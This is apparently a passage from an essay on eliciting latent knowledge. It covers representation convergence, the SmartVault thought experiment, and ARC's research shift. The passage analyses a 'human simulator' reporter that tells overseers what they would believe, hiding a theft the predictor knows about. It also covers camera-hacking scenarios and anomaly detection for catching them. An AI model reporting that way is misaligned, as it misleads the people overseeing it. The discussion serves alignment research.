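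In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that the important contrast is between which items are related and how far apart they are. They linked all the items in each model into a single network, keeping the total length of the connections as short as possible. Models increasingly agreed on which items these connections joined, but much less on their lengths. However, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared connections joined an item to its single nearest neighbor, so this measure mostly repeats the earlier one. They also showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend, and concluded that whether models converge on the overall arrangement is still an open question.

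Convergence may also depend on the training method. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, studied models that learn to give similar embeddings to paired inputs without giving every input the same embedding. They proved that separately trained image and text models of this type learn the same embedding up to a rotation if each pair consists of two observations of related scenes, such as two photographs or two captions. The proof assumes perfect training, the same pattern of pairs for images and text, observations that fully determine the scene, and a solution that is unique up to rotation.

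Captions don't fully determine a scene, but the prediction held up fairly well. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, a text model with 109 million parameters that learned from several descriptions of each scene had an 18.4% overlap with a vision model. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times larger, had 15.4%. Balestriero and LeCun think ordinary language models use more of their capacity on an author's wording and style because they learn to continue documents.

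Nearly all these tests use static data such as pictures and text, but the SmartVault's predictor has to forecast the results of an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among such models as largely unexplored.

### A common world or a common library

Agreement between two models could come from the world they both describe or from the human material they both learned from. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two separate sets of passages, but they did not control for overlap in the embedding models' own training data. Those models may have similar embeddings partly because they were trained on many of the same web pages. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) argues that vision and language models have little training data in common, but acknowledges that separating the effects of shared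 data from those of shared world structure remains an open question.

Even images and text can be connected indirectly. Most of the text that Balestriero and LeCun used for the model that outscored Qwen2.5-72B came from an image captioner, which processed the images with a version of CLIP. Their text model was never given an image, but it learned from descriptions that depended on what another network had detected in images. People also choose which scenes to photograph and which features to mention, so human interests shape both kinds of data.

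Similar architecture can produce agreement too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues criticized, and reports an average similarity of 0.864 between randomly initialized language models but only 0.612 between trained ones. The paper attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics. A high score is therefore evidence of a common model of reality only if it exceeds the score for untrained networks.

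Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, avoided the problem of overlapping text by inventing pairs of languages. Each language builds sentences in levels, from abstract content down to individual words. The two languages in a pair have the same rules for the upper levels but different rules and symbols for the lower ones. Networks trained on only one language each still gave a sentence and its translation similar neighborhoods, especially in the networks' middle layers. So networks can converge without sharing any words, if the same hidden structure generates their data.

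This is good evidence that convergence doesn't require shared text. But Doshi and colleagues built the shared structure into the languages themselves. Someone training a reporter would need to know whether camera footage and human concepts have enough structure in common.

Good predictions don't guarantee similar representations, either. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared image classifiers with different training histories. In one experiment, their final accuracies were within about 0.1 percentage points of each other on average, but their internal representations still differed. This is compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which shows only that certain variables can be recovered from both models, not that the models' internal representations are similar.

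### What a matching structure leaves open

There are eight ways to match the corners of two identical squares so that all the distances agree, counting rotations and reflections. For two copies of a four-sided figure whose six distances between corners are all different, there is only one. A method like vec2vec, which has no paired examples, can succeed only if one model's embeddings form a shape irregular enough to fit the other's in just one way.

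Balestriero and LeCun prove a version of this for their models. The embeddings have the same average and the same spread in every direction, and rotating them changes neither. Researchers therefore can't use averages and correlations from unpaired data to find the rotation that relates the images to the text. For embeddings with *k* dimensions, *k* suitable pairs are enough to find it. Without pairs, researchers have to rely on finer irregularities in the data.

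One test of this used photographs and captions from Flickr and an existing method for matching two sets of points. Without any known pairs, the method ranked the right caption first for 16.4% of the images on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. Results varied widely between attempts. But the method also scores how well the two shapes fit in each attempt, again without using pairs, and in all six cases the best-scoring attempt out of five was also the most accurate. So the less accurate matches fit less well than the best one, and here the structure helped to show which translation was better.

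Even then, two models may have the same structure without using the same coordinates. Doshi and colleagues distinguish *similarity*, where two languages have the same neighborhoods inside a network, from *alignment*, where the network also encodes the shared information along the same directions. A probe trained to read the network's activations in one language will work in the other only if the languages are aligned. In their experiments, alignment required enough sentences that mixed the two languages, while similarity hardly depended on such sentences.

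These experiments also have an independent fact about which match is correct, which a translator may lack. Two text embeddings match if they came from the same passage, and a caption matches the picture it was written for. Before anyone reveals the pairs, the problem is like the shopper's bag of fruit. Success shows that shape alone can sometimes identify the right answer, but it doesn't show that there would be a right answer if nothing paired the items.

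*Translating Neuralese* (2017) studied artificial agents that had invented their own messages. No parallel text paired these messages with human ones, and even a human message and an agent's message sent in the same situation might have served different purposes. The paper therefore defined translation by how both kinds of message relate to a common environment.

A perfect match between two networks would not settle what they represent. If both are predictors, for example, it would leave open whether a state they share means "diamond" or "diamond or perfect copy". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for determining content.

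### A copy that fools both cameras

The natural latent conditions have the same problem. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the footage from two cameras in the SmartVault. Both cameras show whether something that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal, and suppose nothing else connects their footage. "A diamond or a perfect copy is on the pedestal" then meets both conditions, so the theorem guarantees that anyone can recover it from any model that explains how the two sets of footage are related. "The real diamond is on the pedestal" fails redundancy, because neither camera can distinguish the diamond from the copy.

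The error bound can make this problem look less serious than it is, because it limits average uncertainty, and the rare cases that matter most hardly affect the average. Suppose a perfect copy is on the pedestal one day in 1,000. On a day when the footage looks normal, the uncertainty about whether the diamond is real is only about 0.011 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation of that question to within about 0.02 bits, a much smaller error than for Carol's coin. But a model that records only what the cameras show already meets this guarantee, even though it misses every theft that involves a copy.

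Adding observations can help. If a jeweler's test and a chemical analysis each reveal whether the diamond is real, its authenticity satisfies redundancy for those two observations. But the theorem then requires both models to make the same predictions about the tests, and it requires Bob's model to explain how the test results are related. A predictor trained only on camera footage might not predict those results at all. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a translation for concepts that go beyond any available test, such as absolute velocity in Newton's physics, however many observations we add.

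### Two readings of the same results

A Quinean could accept all of this. Quine never doubted that translators can match sentences closely tied to observation, and redundancy requires a variable to be recoverable from either of two observations. The theorem does not help with absolute velocity, which is where the two theories a foreign physicist might hold differ. It also does not rule out proxy functions, since they preserve all the relations among variables.

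*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) treats the indeterminacy of translation as a statistical problem of non-identifiability, where the same observations support different estimates. A Quinean would be less happy with this approach because it assumes that there is something to estimate, as there is with the shopper's fruit.

A follower of Chomsky could reply that the theorem covers more than observation sentences, since it also applies to variables like a coin's bias or a gas's temperature, which nobody sees directly but which explain a great deal. The theorem also makes some disagreements about a network harmless. Even if researchers can't agree which of several internal variables is Bob's latent, they can recover a natural latent from any candidate that satisfies mediation and makes the same predictions.

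Someone testing whether the world alone makes networks agree must control for similar architecture, but to a Chomskian, that similarity resembles the innate structure that leads children to the same grammar from different experiences. *Concept Alignment* (2024) takes a related position, answering Quine's challenge by grounding mutual understanding in a shared conceptual structure rather than in linguistic performance. But innate structure helps only learners who share it. Two language models may converge because they have similar designs, but this would not explain agreement between a person and a video predictor.

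The failed vec2vec runs are worth checking for rival translations. If one satisfied all the training penalties as well as a successful run but matched different passages, the two translations would fit the structure equally well. Chomsky's side could point out that one of them gets the passages wrong. Quine's side could agree, because anyone can check which passage produced an embedding, but ask what would show that a translation is wrong when it involves a concept that no observation can check.

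## Whether eliciting latent knowledge is ill-posed or only hard

Mathematicians call a problem *well-posed* if a solution exists, is unique, and changes little when the data change little. Working out the fixed prices of an apple and an orange from a shop's bills can fail each condition. If one bill charges 3 dollars for an apple and an orange and another charges 4 dollars for the same purchase, no prices fit both. If there is only one bill, many pairs of prices fit it. If 100 apples and 100 oranges cost 200 dollars, and 100 apples and 101 oranges cost 201, each fruit costs 1 dollar. But if someone misreads the second total as 202, an orange comes out at 2 dollars and an apple at nothing.

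Eliciting latent knowledge could fail any of these conditions. It could also meet all of them and still go unsolved, because training may not find the correct reporter even if exactly one exists.

The conditions make more sense for answers than for reporters. Two reporters with different wiring can give the same answers, and then it doesn't matter which one training produces. Christiano and colleagues count a solution as successful if the model predicts about as well and as fast as before, and never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer, which doesn't require a unique reporter. So we can ask, for each question and situation, whether there is exactly one right answer and whether a small change would overturn it.

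Whether the problem is well-posed also depends on what counts as the data. If the data are only the answers people gave in training, it isn't, because the human simulator and the direct translator both fit them. But this is ordinary underdetermination, as with the shopper's bill. Once we add the fact that a thief has taken the diamond, only the direct translator's answer is right.

*ELK Thought Dump* discusses the philosophers' radical interpreter, who would have access to the physical facts about the world if needed. People who train a reporter don't have that access, so they can't train it on the facts that would expose the human simulator. The human simulator is therefore an example of training going wrong, and it isn't evidence that there is no latent knowledge to find.

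### A correct reporter written out in full

To state the difference between the two reporters exactly, suppose that a person's model of the world consists of a set of possible histories *s*, a probability *P*(*s*) for each, and a rule *O*(*s*) for what the records of that history would contain. The records, ω, include the video and the AI's actions. The AI's model has its own histories *s*′, with probabilities *P*′ and a rule *O*′. Let Answer(*q*, …) be the answer that a person would give to a question *q* if they held certain beliefs about which human history is the actual one. Then the reporters are:

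Human simulator: Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω))

Direct translator: Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω)))

The human simulator works out which human histories would explain the records. The direct translator works out which of the AI's histories would explain them, and then uses a function *c* to convert those into human histories.

Suppose the AI's model distinguishes a history in which the diamond stays put from one in which a thief rigs the camera. The function *c* converts the first into "the diamond is there" and the second into "a thief has rigged the camera". The human simulator in effect uses another function, which converts both into "the diamond is there", because a person would conclude that from either set of records. The two functions agree whenever the records aren't misleading. The human simulator may be simpler, since it needs only *P* and *O*, while *c* could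 be very complicated.

In this notation, *q* has a right answer only if some function qualifies as *c*. If several functions qualify equally well, they must all lead to the same answer to *q*, though they can differ in other ways.

Christiano and colleagues discuss functions that would translate an AI's model of the world into a person's, but admit that they have no precise way to specify what these functions should do "or even why we ...". Their intuition is that the AI and the person both predict well because their models both correspond somehow to reality, so one could translate from the AI's model to reality and then from reality to the person's model.

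In one of their examples, set in the Game of Life, they can say exactly what *c* is. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead. The predictor has learned these rules and assigns probabilities to possible histories of the whole grid. People in this world observe only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain the totals by positing types of objects, such as one that has size 5 and moves diagonally.

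Each type of object is a pattern of cells, so *c* is little more than a list of patterns. If someone asks how likely it is that a certain object will be at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories with the right pattern there. Suppose the predictor assigns 10% probability to those histories and 90% to histories in which something else at that place produces the same totals. The direct translator then answers 10%. The human simulator works only from the totals, so its answer could be close to 100%.

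This problem is well-posed by construction, but it can still be hard. The direct translator has to store every cell of every pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues assume that its length grows more slowly. If the patterns are large enough, training that favors simple reporters will select the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think the same could happen with training that favors fast reporters.

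### Working without a definition of knowledge

For diamonds and thieves, nobody can write down such a list of patterns. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model "knows", and they don't expect a formal definition of the problem until someone solves it. Until then, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

They do give a list of signs. Suppose a model's answer is that the diamond is on the pedestal, when a thief has in fact taken it. They would take the following together as strong evidence that the model knew better:

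- The question is plainly about something in the world, both in this situation and in the relevant training examples.
- The two answers are very different.
- The diamond's whereabouts have observable effects, which people roughly understand.
- The model can predict how people talk about diamonds, including in hypothetical cases, and it answers correctly when people can check.
- The best prediction of the video depends on what happened to the diamond.
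- Some feature of the model's computation reliably goes along with what happened to the diamond, and the model predicts better because of this.
- In this particular case, that feature made the model's prediction more accurate than it would have been if the diamond had stayed put.

The first two signs exclude questions with several acceptable answers, such as whether a diamond on the threshold is in the vault. The last three require the model to have something to report. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that knowledge always shows all these signs, and they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary situation.

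They use the list in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train a reporter. The breaker describes a predictor for which that method might fail. The builder then explains what the right reporter would do in that case, and the breaker looks for a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The Alignment Research Center reviewed the 197 entries to its ELK prize similarly, grouping about 90% of them into families by the counterexamples they faced.

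This game is a sensible way to find out that a method fails, since people can recognize a clear case of withheld knowledge without a definition. It is much less useful for showing that a method works, because that claim covers every predictor, including those for which nobody can say what the right reporter would do. The game also selects for well-posed cases, because the builder has to describe the right reporter before the breaker can produce a bad one. A long record of counterexamples is therefore good evidence that the problem is hard where it is well-posed, but hardly any evidence about how often it is well-posed.

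Arguments that the problem is impossible tend to have the opposite weakness. If it is unclear whether the model knows something, a reporter that leaves it out hasn't clearly failed. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works for every predictor.

Christiano and colleagues also hope that plain questions are enough for safety. If things are going well, nobody should have to settle a borderline case to find out whether people are alive and healthy. In their example, someone asks a man called Bob for a random number, and he replies "7". Even if tiny machines in his brain nudged him toward 7, Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the explanation, because the person asking has no concept that distinguishes the machines from other noise in the brain. But suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and Bob replies "Paris" only because a machine has replaced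 the part of his brain that remembers such things. Then "he learned it in school" is plainly wrong. So whether a question has a right answer can depend on the person's concepts as well as on what the model knows.

### What one wrong label can do

Training can be as unstable as the bills for 100 apples. Suppose people mislabel *m* of the training scenes because something on the video fooled them. The human simulator reproduces all of these mistakes, while the direct translator's answers differ from the labels *m* times. Suppose also that training penalizes a reporter's length, so that it minimizes

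(number of mismatched labels) + λ × (length).

If the human simulator has length *K*ₕ and the direct translator has length *K*𝒹, training prefers the direct translator only if

*m* < λ(*K*ₕ − *K*𝒹).

If λ is 0.1 and the human simulator is 50 units longer, the direct translator is still selected with four wrong labels but not with six. If the two are equally long, one wrong label is enough to select the human simulator. If the direct translator is longer, as it is for large enough patterns in the Game of Life, the human simulator is selected even when every label is right.

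Christiano and colleagues think there are many promising ways to deal with wrong labels. People could penalize an answer only if they are confident another answer is better. An AI critic could point out how they might be mistaken, and they could recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter. If 10,000 labels are enough to train a reporter and the error rate is well below 1 in 10,000, the labels will probably contain no errors. Christiano and colleagues are more worried that training might produce the human simulator even with perfect labels.

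None of this makes the right answer unstable. A wrong label can change which reporter training selects, but it doesn't move the diamond.

If, as Lewis thought, a system believes whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, then the right answer could be unstable when two interpretations with opposite answers score almost equally. One more hour of training might reverse what the predictor believes while hardly changing what it does. This seems unlikely for a theft that the predictor has to track to predict the video correctly, but it is easier to imagine for a concept only loosely related to anything the predictor computes.

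### A solution that could extend itself

Another argument supposes that someone has solved the problem and derives something hard to believe. For a yes-or-no question and a set *C* of situations, let *Y* be the situations in *C* where the true answer is yes, and let *E* be the easy situations that people can label themselves. A good method for finding reporters should guarantee safety and usefulness. Safety means that the reporter answers yes only in situations that belong to *Y*. Usefulness means that it answers yes in at least one situation outside *E*, since otherwise people wouldn't need it.

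We can then add the reporter's new answers to the training labels and run the method again. If two reporters answer yes only inside *Y*, so does a combined reporter that answers yes whenever either of them does. The reporter therefore stays safe as it answers yes in more cases. If the method can always be useful while part of *Y* is left to find, nothing stops the process before it has found all of *Y*. A few easy labels would eventually produce a reporter that recognizes every yes, however strange the situation.

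The easy labels seem unlikely to contain so much information, because people extend their concepts to strange situations partly according to what they care about. If surgery turned a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, its organs would look normal, but the dog would starve because it couldn't live on any food now on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. To classify the diamond as safe and the dog as unhealthy, a reporter seems to need information about what people value in diamonds and dogs, which labels like "the diamond is in the vault" don't obviously provide. So perhaps no method can offer both guarantees.

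This argument is informal, and several of its steps are doubtful. One problem is that usefulness as defined is very easy to achieve. Suppose a reporter can classify any text of up to 100,000 characters by topic. We can add a rule that if a longer text ends in a space, the reporter deletes the space and tries again. The first round covers some texts with 100,001 characters, the next covers some with 100,002, and so on forever. Each round adds new texts that are no harder to classify than the old ones.

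The argument also requires every new label to be right. If each one has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that the first 10,000 are all right is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Later rounds would build on any mistakes. Researchers could train several reporters on different sensors and accept only the answers on which they all agree, but this helps only to the extent that the reporters make different mistakes.

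A more basic objection is that training can't create information. If two possible worlds agree on every easy label but differ about some strange situation, a reporter that must never wrongly answer yes can't answer yes about that situation. Programs can learn to tell cats from dogs, even though any set of labeled photographs also fits some other rule, because they start with assumptions that usually work. But such assumptions can't guarantee that a reporter will never wrongly answer yes.

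The most important assumption here is that every situation in *C* has a true answer. A safety guarantee doesn't require this, although one could argue that without a true boundary between yes and no, there would be no fact for the reporter to get right and the guarantee would have no basis. Suppose some situations are clearly yes, some clearly no, and some neither. A reporter that answers yes only in the clear yes cases is still safe, even though nothing settles the unclear ones. Repeating the process would at most find all the clear yes cases, and the question of whether a mirror-image dog is healthy may not have a clear answer.

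This reply doesn't answer the whole argument, because the reporter still has to find out where the clear cases end, and that may depend on what people value. So the argument gives some reason to doubt that there is always a single right answer when a situation forces people to extend a concept, but no reason to doubt that there is one in a clear case, such as when a thief has the diamond in a bag.

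### Truth that comes too cheaply

*For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes why honest translation may not be unique. Suppose we could guarantee that training produces only honest reporters, meaning that each has a dictionary from English words to parts of the predictor and gives only answers that are true according to that dictionary. Because the human teacher is still the only source of feedback, training will favor any dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true, and nothing in the process will correct a dictionary that maps words to the wrong parts of the predictor.

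Truth according to some dictionary is cheap, as Williams's argument against Lewis showed. The post calls a reporter that exploits this a *Gödelizer*, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation. When a thief has left a fake diamond, a simple Gödelizer could work like this:

1. Work out what the teacher would say after watching the video, namely "The diamond is on the pedestal."
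2. Pick any two of the predictor's neurons, say numbers 17 and 402. Let "the diamond" refer to neuron 17 and "the pedestal" refer to neuron 402, and let "is on" be true of that pair.
3. Check the sentence against this dictionary. It is true, so give it as the answer.
4. For the next question, extend the dictionary or make a new one.

The neurons may have nothing to do with diamonds. More labels won't necessarily expose a bad dictionary, because a dictionary that makes some sentences true also makes their logical consequences true.

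This Gödelizer gives the same answers as the human simulator, so constructing a dictionary may seem pointless. The post accepts that the example looks contrived. It suggests that a reporter might learn to construct suitable dictionaries without separately simulating the teacher, but leaves that for further research.

Even a contrived Gödelizer shows that we don't constrain a reporter by requiring its answers to be true of the predictor under some interpretation. Similarly, we don't constrain an algorithm by requiring that some unrestricted map fit it to a network. If that were the only standard, no question would have a unique right answer, even one about a plain theft. But we have stricter standards. If neuron 17 has nothing to do with the diamond, changing its activation won't affect the predicted video the way moving the diamond would, so an ordinary intervention can rule out the dictionary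 in step 2. For questions like this one, training can go wrong by producing a reporter whose answers are true only under a contrived interpretation, but that doesn't show that the problem is ill-posed.

The post also rejects the opposite approach of building a reporter that finds out the truth about the vault by any means it can, which would amount to automating science. It argues that a reporter should instead tell people what the predictor believes, whether or not those beliefs are true.

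It proposes training such a reporter on the answers of experts in mechanistic interpretability. They would interpret small pieces of the network first and larger ones later, so that the reporter learns to use the network's structure. They would also follow the network as it develops, since a state's origin might help determine what it represents, just as a name's origin helps determine what it refers to on Kripke's account. For example, if the next batch of training data teaches the network to recognize cats, they can watch for a new cat detector.

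This should help against dictionaries that ignore how the network works. But it doesn't help the experts choose between two interpretations that both fit the network's structure, and the post admits that the reporter would copy the experts' systematic errors. Christiano and colleagues have a related concern about interpretability in general. They think it is hardest when a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internal states, because a reporter can then easily "make up" the structure the experts are looking for.

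### Knowledge is easier to pin down than belief

Whether there is a unique correct mapping depends partly on whether people want to learn what the predictor knows or everything it believes. Suppose two mappings both respect the predictor's structure, but one pairs "the diamond is in the room" with a variable that tracks the diamond, and the other pairs it with a variable that tracks what viewers would think. By the standard of Christiano and colleagues, the right variable is one that reliably matches the diamond's actual location, and only the first variable does. A fact about the diamond therefore determines which mapping is correct, even if nothing inside the predictor would.

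Quine's linguist can't rely as directly on facts about the world, because the foreigner might be wrong about them. The same problem arises when a predictor is wrong. Suppose two of its variables had always matched the diamond's location until one indicated a theft that didn't happen. We can't tell from the diamond's location whether the predictor falsely believed there was a theft or that variable never represented thefts. So we face all of Quine's question if we want to know the predictor's beliefs, true or false, but can avoid much of it if we want only its knowledge.

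For that second person, it is still unclear whether the predictor has the knowledge at all, because a complicated enough mapping can compute the answer itself. Christiano and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the predictor do better because of the feature, but they have no precise test for this. So even for plain questions about the diamond, it can be unclear whether the predictor has any knowledge to elicit.

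These considerations give different verdicts for different questions:

| Question | Is there one right answer to elicit? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Has a thief taken the diamond, when the predictor uses this to forecast the video? | Yes | Training may select the human simulator |
| Is a diamond halfway across the threshold in the vault? | No, several answers are acceptable | The words don't settle it |
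| Is this a real diamond or a perfect copy, when the predictor responds to both in the same way? | No, although there is a fact about the stone | The predictor has no information to report |
| Is the mirror-image dog healthy? | Perhaps not | People may first have to decide how to extend "healthy" |
| Will the mirror-image dog starve, when the predictor tracks this? | Yes | People may not think to ask |

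### What the Center tries to estimate now

The Alignment Research Center has since looked for questions that it can define more exactly. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding an explanation of why the predictor's videos show the diamond staying in the vault. If a new video shows the same thing for a different reason, such as a screen in front of the camera, people can treat it as suspicious without asking the predictor anything. But the Center didn't yet have an adequate notion of "explanation".

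This approach also risks making success a matter of definition. If "the predictor knows about the theft" just means that the usual explanation doesn't apply, no example could show that the method had missed something the predictor knew.

*Competing with sampling* describes how the Center reorganized its work in 2025 around the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), also describes this shift. The visitor had found that ELK made sense philosophically but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

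The new goal rests on a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. You can estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. According to the conjecture, there is always a method that works from a description of the network, such as its weights, and does at least as well on average. The average output is a much clearer and more stable target than the network's knowledge. It is a single number that doesn't depend on what any internal state means, and small changes to the weights usually change it only slightly.

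*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives Michael Winer's personal view, as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), of where this research is going. The hope is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if it has never done so in testing, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold. ARC still refers readers to its 2021 report on ELK for its broader agenda.

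Winer's account also gives an example of a problem that could be extremely hard without being ill-posed. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no feasible inspection of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network, there would still be a fact about which algorithm they had started with, but nobody could recover it from the weights. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears, much as the LessWrong post recommends for a network's concepts.

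The Center also needs to define a catastrophe before it can estimate the chance of one. Winer's plan requires a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, and Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. A function that scored only what cameras show would give a perfect score to a world where someone had hacked the cameras. Winer hopes anomaly detection could help distinguish such a world from a good one, as the reporter had to do for the SmartVault.

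## How to answer when acceptable translations disagree

Suppose several mappings from human concepts to a predictor's variables are consistent with every experiment, and nothing makes one of them the correct one. A reporter may still be able to answer most questions, because the mappings may agree on the answers. For example, two mappings can disagree about a diamond on the threshold but agree that a stolen diamond is gone.

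The philosopher Hartry Field worked out a rule for such cases in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His example was Newton's word "mass". Physicists can now distinguish a body's *rest mass*, which is the same at every speed, from its *relativistic mass*, which is its momentum divided by its velocity and increases with speed. Newton had one word. He believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass doesn't depend on its speed. The first belief is true only of relativistic mass, and the second only of rest mass.

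Field concluded that nothing about Newton's use of "mass" makes it refer to one quantity rather than the other. In Field's terms, every use of the word *partially denoted* both, so Newton didn't sometimes mean one and sometimes the other. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Field's claim as less sweeping than arguments like Putnam's, which would make all reference indeterminate.

### A fast body with two masses

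The two quantities are related by

relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At 0.6 of the speed of light, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

Field's rule counts a sentence as true if it is true on both readings of "mass", and false if it is false on both. Otherwise, the sentence has no determinate truth value. The rule gives these verdicts for this body.

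| Sentence in Newton's language | Rest mass (1 kg) | Relativistic mass (1.25 kg) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its mass exceeds 0.9 kg | true | true | true |
| Its mass exceeds 1.1 kg | false | true | no determinate answer |
| Its mass exceeds 1.3 kg | false | false | false |
| Its momentum is its mass times its velocity | false | true | no determinate answer |
| Its mass is the same as when it was at rest | true | false | no determinate answer |
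| Its momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same as when it was at rest | false | false | false |

The last sentence is false, although neither half is determinately true or false. We get this result only if we use the same reading for the whole sentence. A reporter should likewise use the same mapping throughout a series of questions. If it switches each time to whichever mapping gives the most welcome answer, its answers may together describe a situation that is impossible on every mapping.

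Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* gives a reason for calling such sentences neither true nor false. Making a sentence more precise should preserve any truth value it already has. We could make "its mass exceeds 1.1 kg" true or false by making it more precise in different ways, so it can't have been either before.

At ordinary speeds, the two readings hardly ever disagree. If a 1-kilogram body moves at 30 kilometers per second, about as fast as the Earth orbits the sun, its relativistic mass is only about 5 micrograms more than its rest mass. Whether its mass exceeds some threshold is indeterminate only if the threshold lies between those two values.

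In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), Field gives an example from before Newton, when nobody distinguished mass from weight. A 10-kilogram rock on the moon has twice the mass of a 5-kilogram rock on Earth but only about a third of its weight. There is no fact about which is "heavier" in the old sense of the word. If both rocks are on Earth, the first is heavier whether the word is taken to mean mass or weight.

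Norton (2010) argues in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that "mass" kept a single referent because there was nothing else nearby for it to refer to. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we conclude it holds ten coins, since it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, Norton thinks Newton and Einstein referred to the same property of the moon, because their theories give the moon almost exactly the same mass. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Einstein meant something entirely different by "mass". It is less convincing against Field, because relativity has two quantities that both match Newton's measurements at low speeds.

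Still, cases like this may be uncommon. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) argues that scientists' definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate.

### Is the jade still there?

The LessWrong post that introduced the Gödelizer applies a similar idea to a reporter. In its example, a vault holds a lump of jade in 1763. A century later, people will discover that they have been calling two minerals "jade", jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, and the AI is considering a plan that would chemically turn it into nephrite. The predictor distinguishes the two minerals and forecasts the change. The owners ask whether the jade will still be in the vault.

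A simple translator would answer yes. The owners wouldn't find the question ambiguous, and the answer is right given their concepts. But if they specifically need jadeite and don't know it yet, the answer leaves out the most important fact.

The post proposes roughly this procedure:

1. List the ways in which people might refine their concepts, perhaps giving more weight to refinements they are more likely to make.
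2. Score each possible answer under each refinement, from 0 for false to 1 for true.
3. Calculate how much each answer's scores vary.
4. If they vary little, average them and give the answer with the highest average.
5. If they vary a lot, give the answer that scores highest under people's present concepts, and warn them that it glosses over details they can't yet understand.

Suppose there are four possible refinements, all with equal weight:

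- **A:** Both minerals are jade.
- **B:** Only jadeite is jade.
- **C:** Anything that carvers can work and sell as jade is jade.
- **D:** Both minerals are jade, but a lump that changes from one to the other becomes a different lump.

The answer "yes" to three questions about the plan would then get these scores. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Average | Variance |
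|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a stone on the pedestal? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Will the lump of jade still be there? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Will the guard's coin land heads? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The reporter can answer the first question without a warning, even though the four refinements disagree about what jade is. The second question gets a warning. It has the same average as the coin question, but for a different reason. The predictor can't predict how the coin will land, whereas it can predict exactly what will happen to the stone. Someone who saw only the averages couldn't tell these cases apart.

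Field's later paper offers another way to express the difference. Roughly, our confidence in an answer should be the probability that it is determinately true, which here means true on every acceptable reading. Our confidences in "yes" and "no" can then add up to less than 1. Suppose the predictor gives the plan a 90% chance of changing the mineral. "Yes" is true on all four refinements only if the mineral stays the same, and "no" is never true on all four. So we should have confidence 0.1 in "yes" and 0 in "no", and the remaining 0.9 is the probability that the question has no determinate answer. For the coin, both confidences are 0.5, so they add up to 1. Averaging over the refinements would give the jade a score of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which would hide the difference between its case and a slightly biased coin toss.

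Field thought no third relation fits the old use of "heavier than" better than having more mass or having more weight. In the jade example, though, "either mineral" fits everything people said about jade in 1763. So perhaps "yes" is true but leaves out something important, and the variance reflects that omission rather than the lack of a determinate answer. The owners would want a warning either way, but it should specify whether the answer is incomplete or indeterminate.

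A reporter can also mislead people by refining their concepts. In another example from the post, people use the word "water" for both water and moonshine, and they want to protect a bottle of moonshine in a vault. A robber swaps it for a bottle of real water. If the reporter uses our more precise meaning of "water", it will answer that a bottle of water is still in the vault. That is true in the reporter's sense, but the owners will think nobody has touched their bottle.

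### Which readings count

Both Field's rule and the post's procedure need a list of acceptable readings. Field explains in a later paper why it is hard to say what belongs on the list. If only correct readings are acceptable, there seems to be just one, on which "rich" is true of rich people, and nothing is indeterminate. If we also accept readings that are neither determinately correct nor determinately incorrect, we are explaining indeterminacy in terms of itself.

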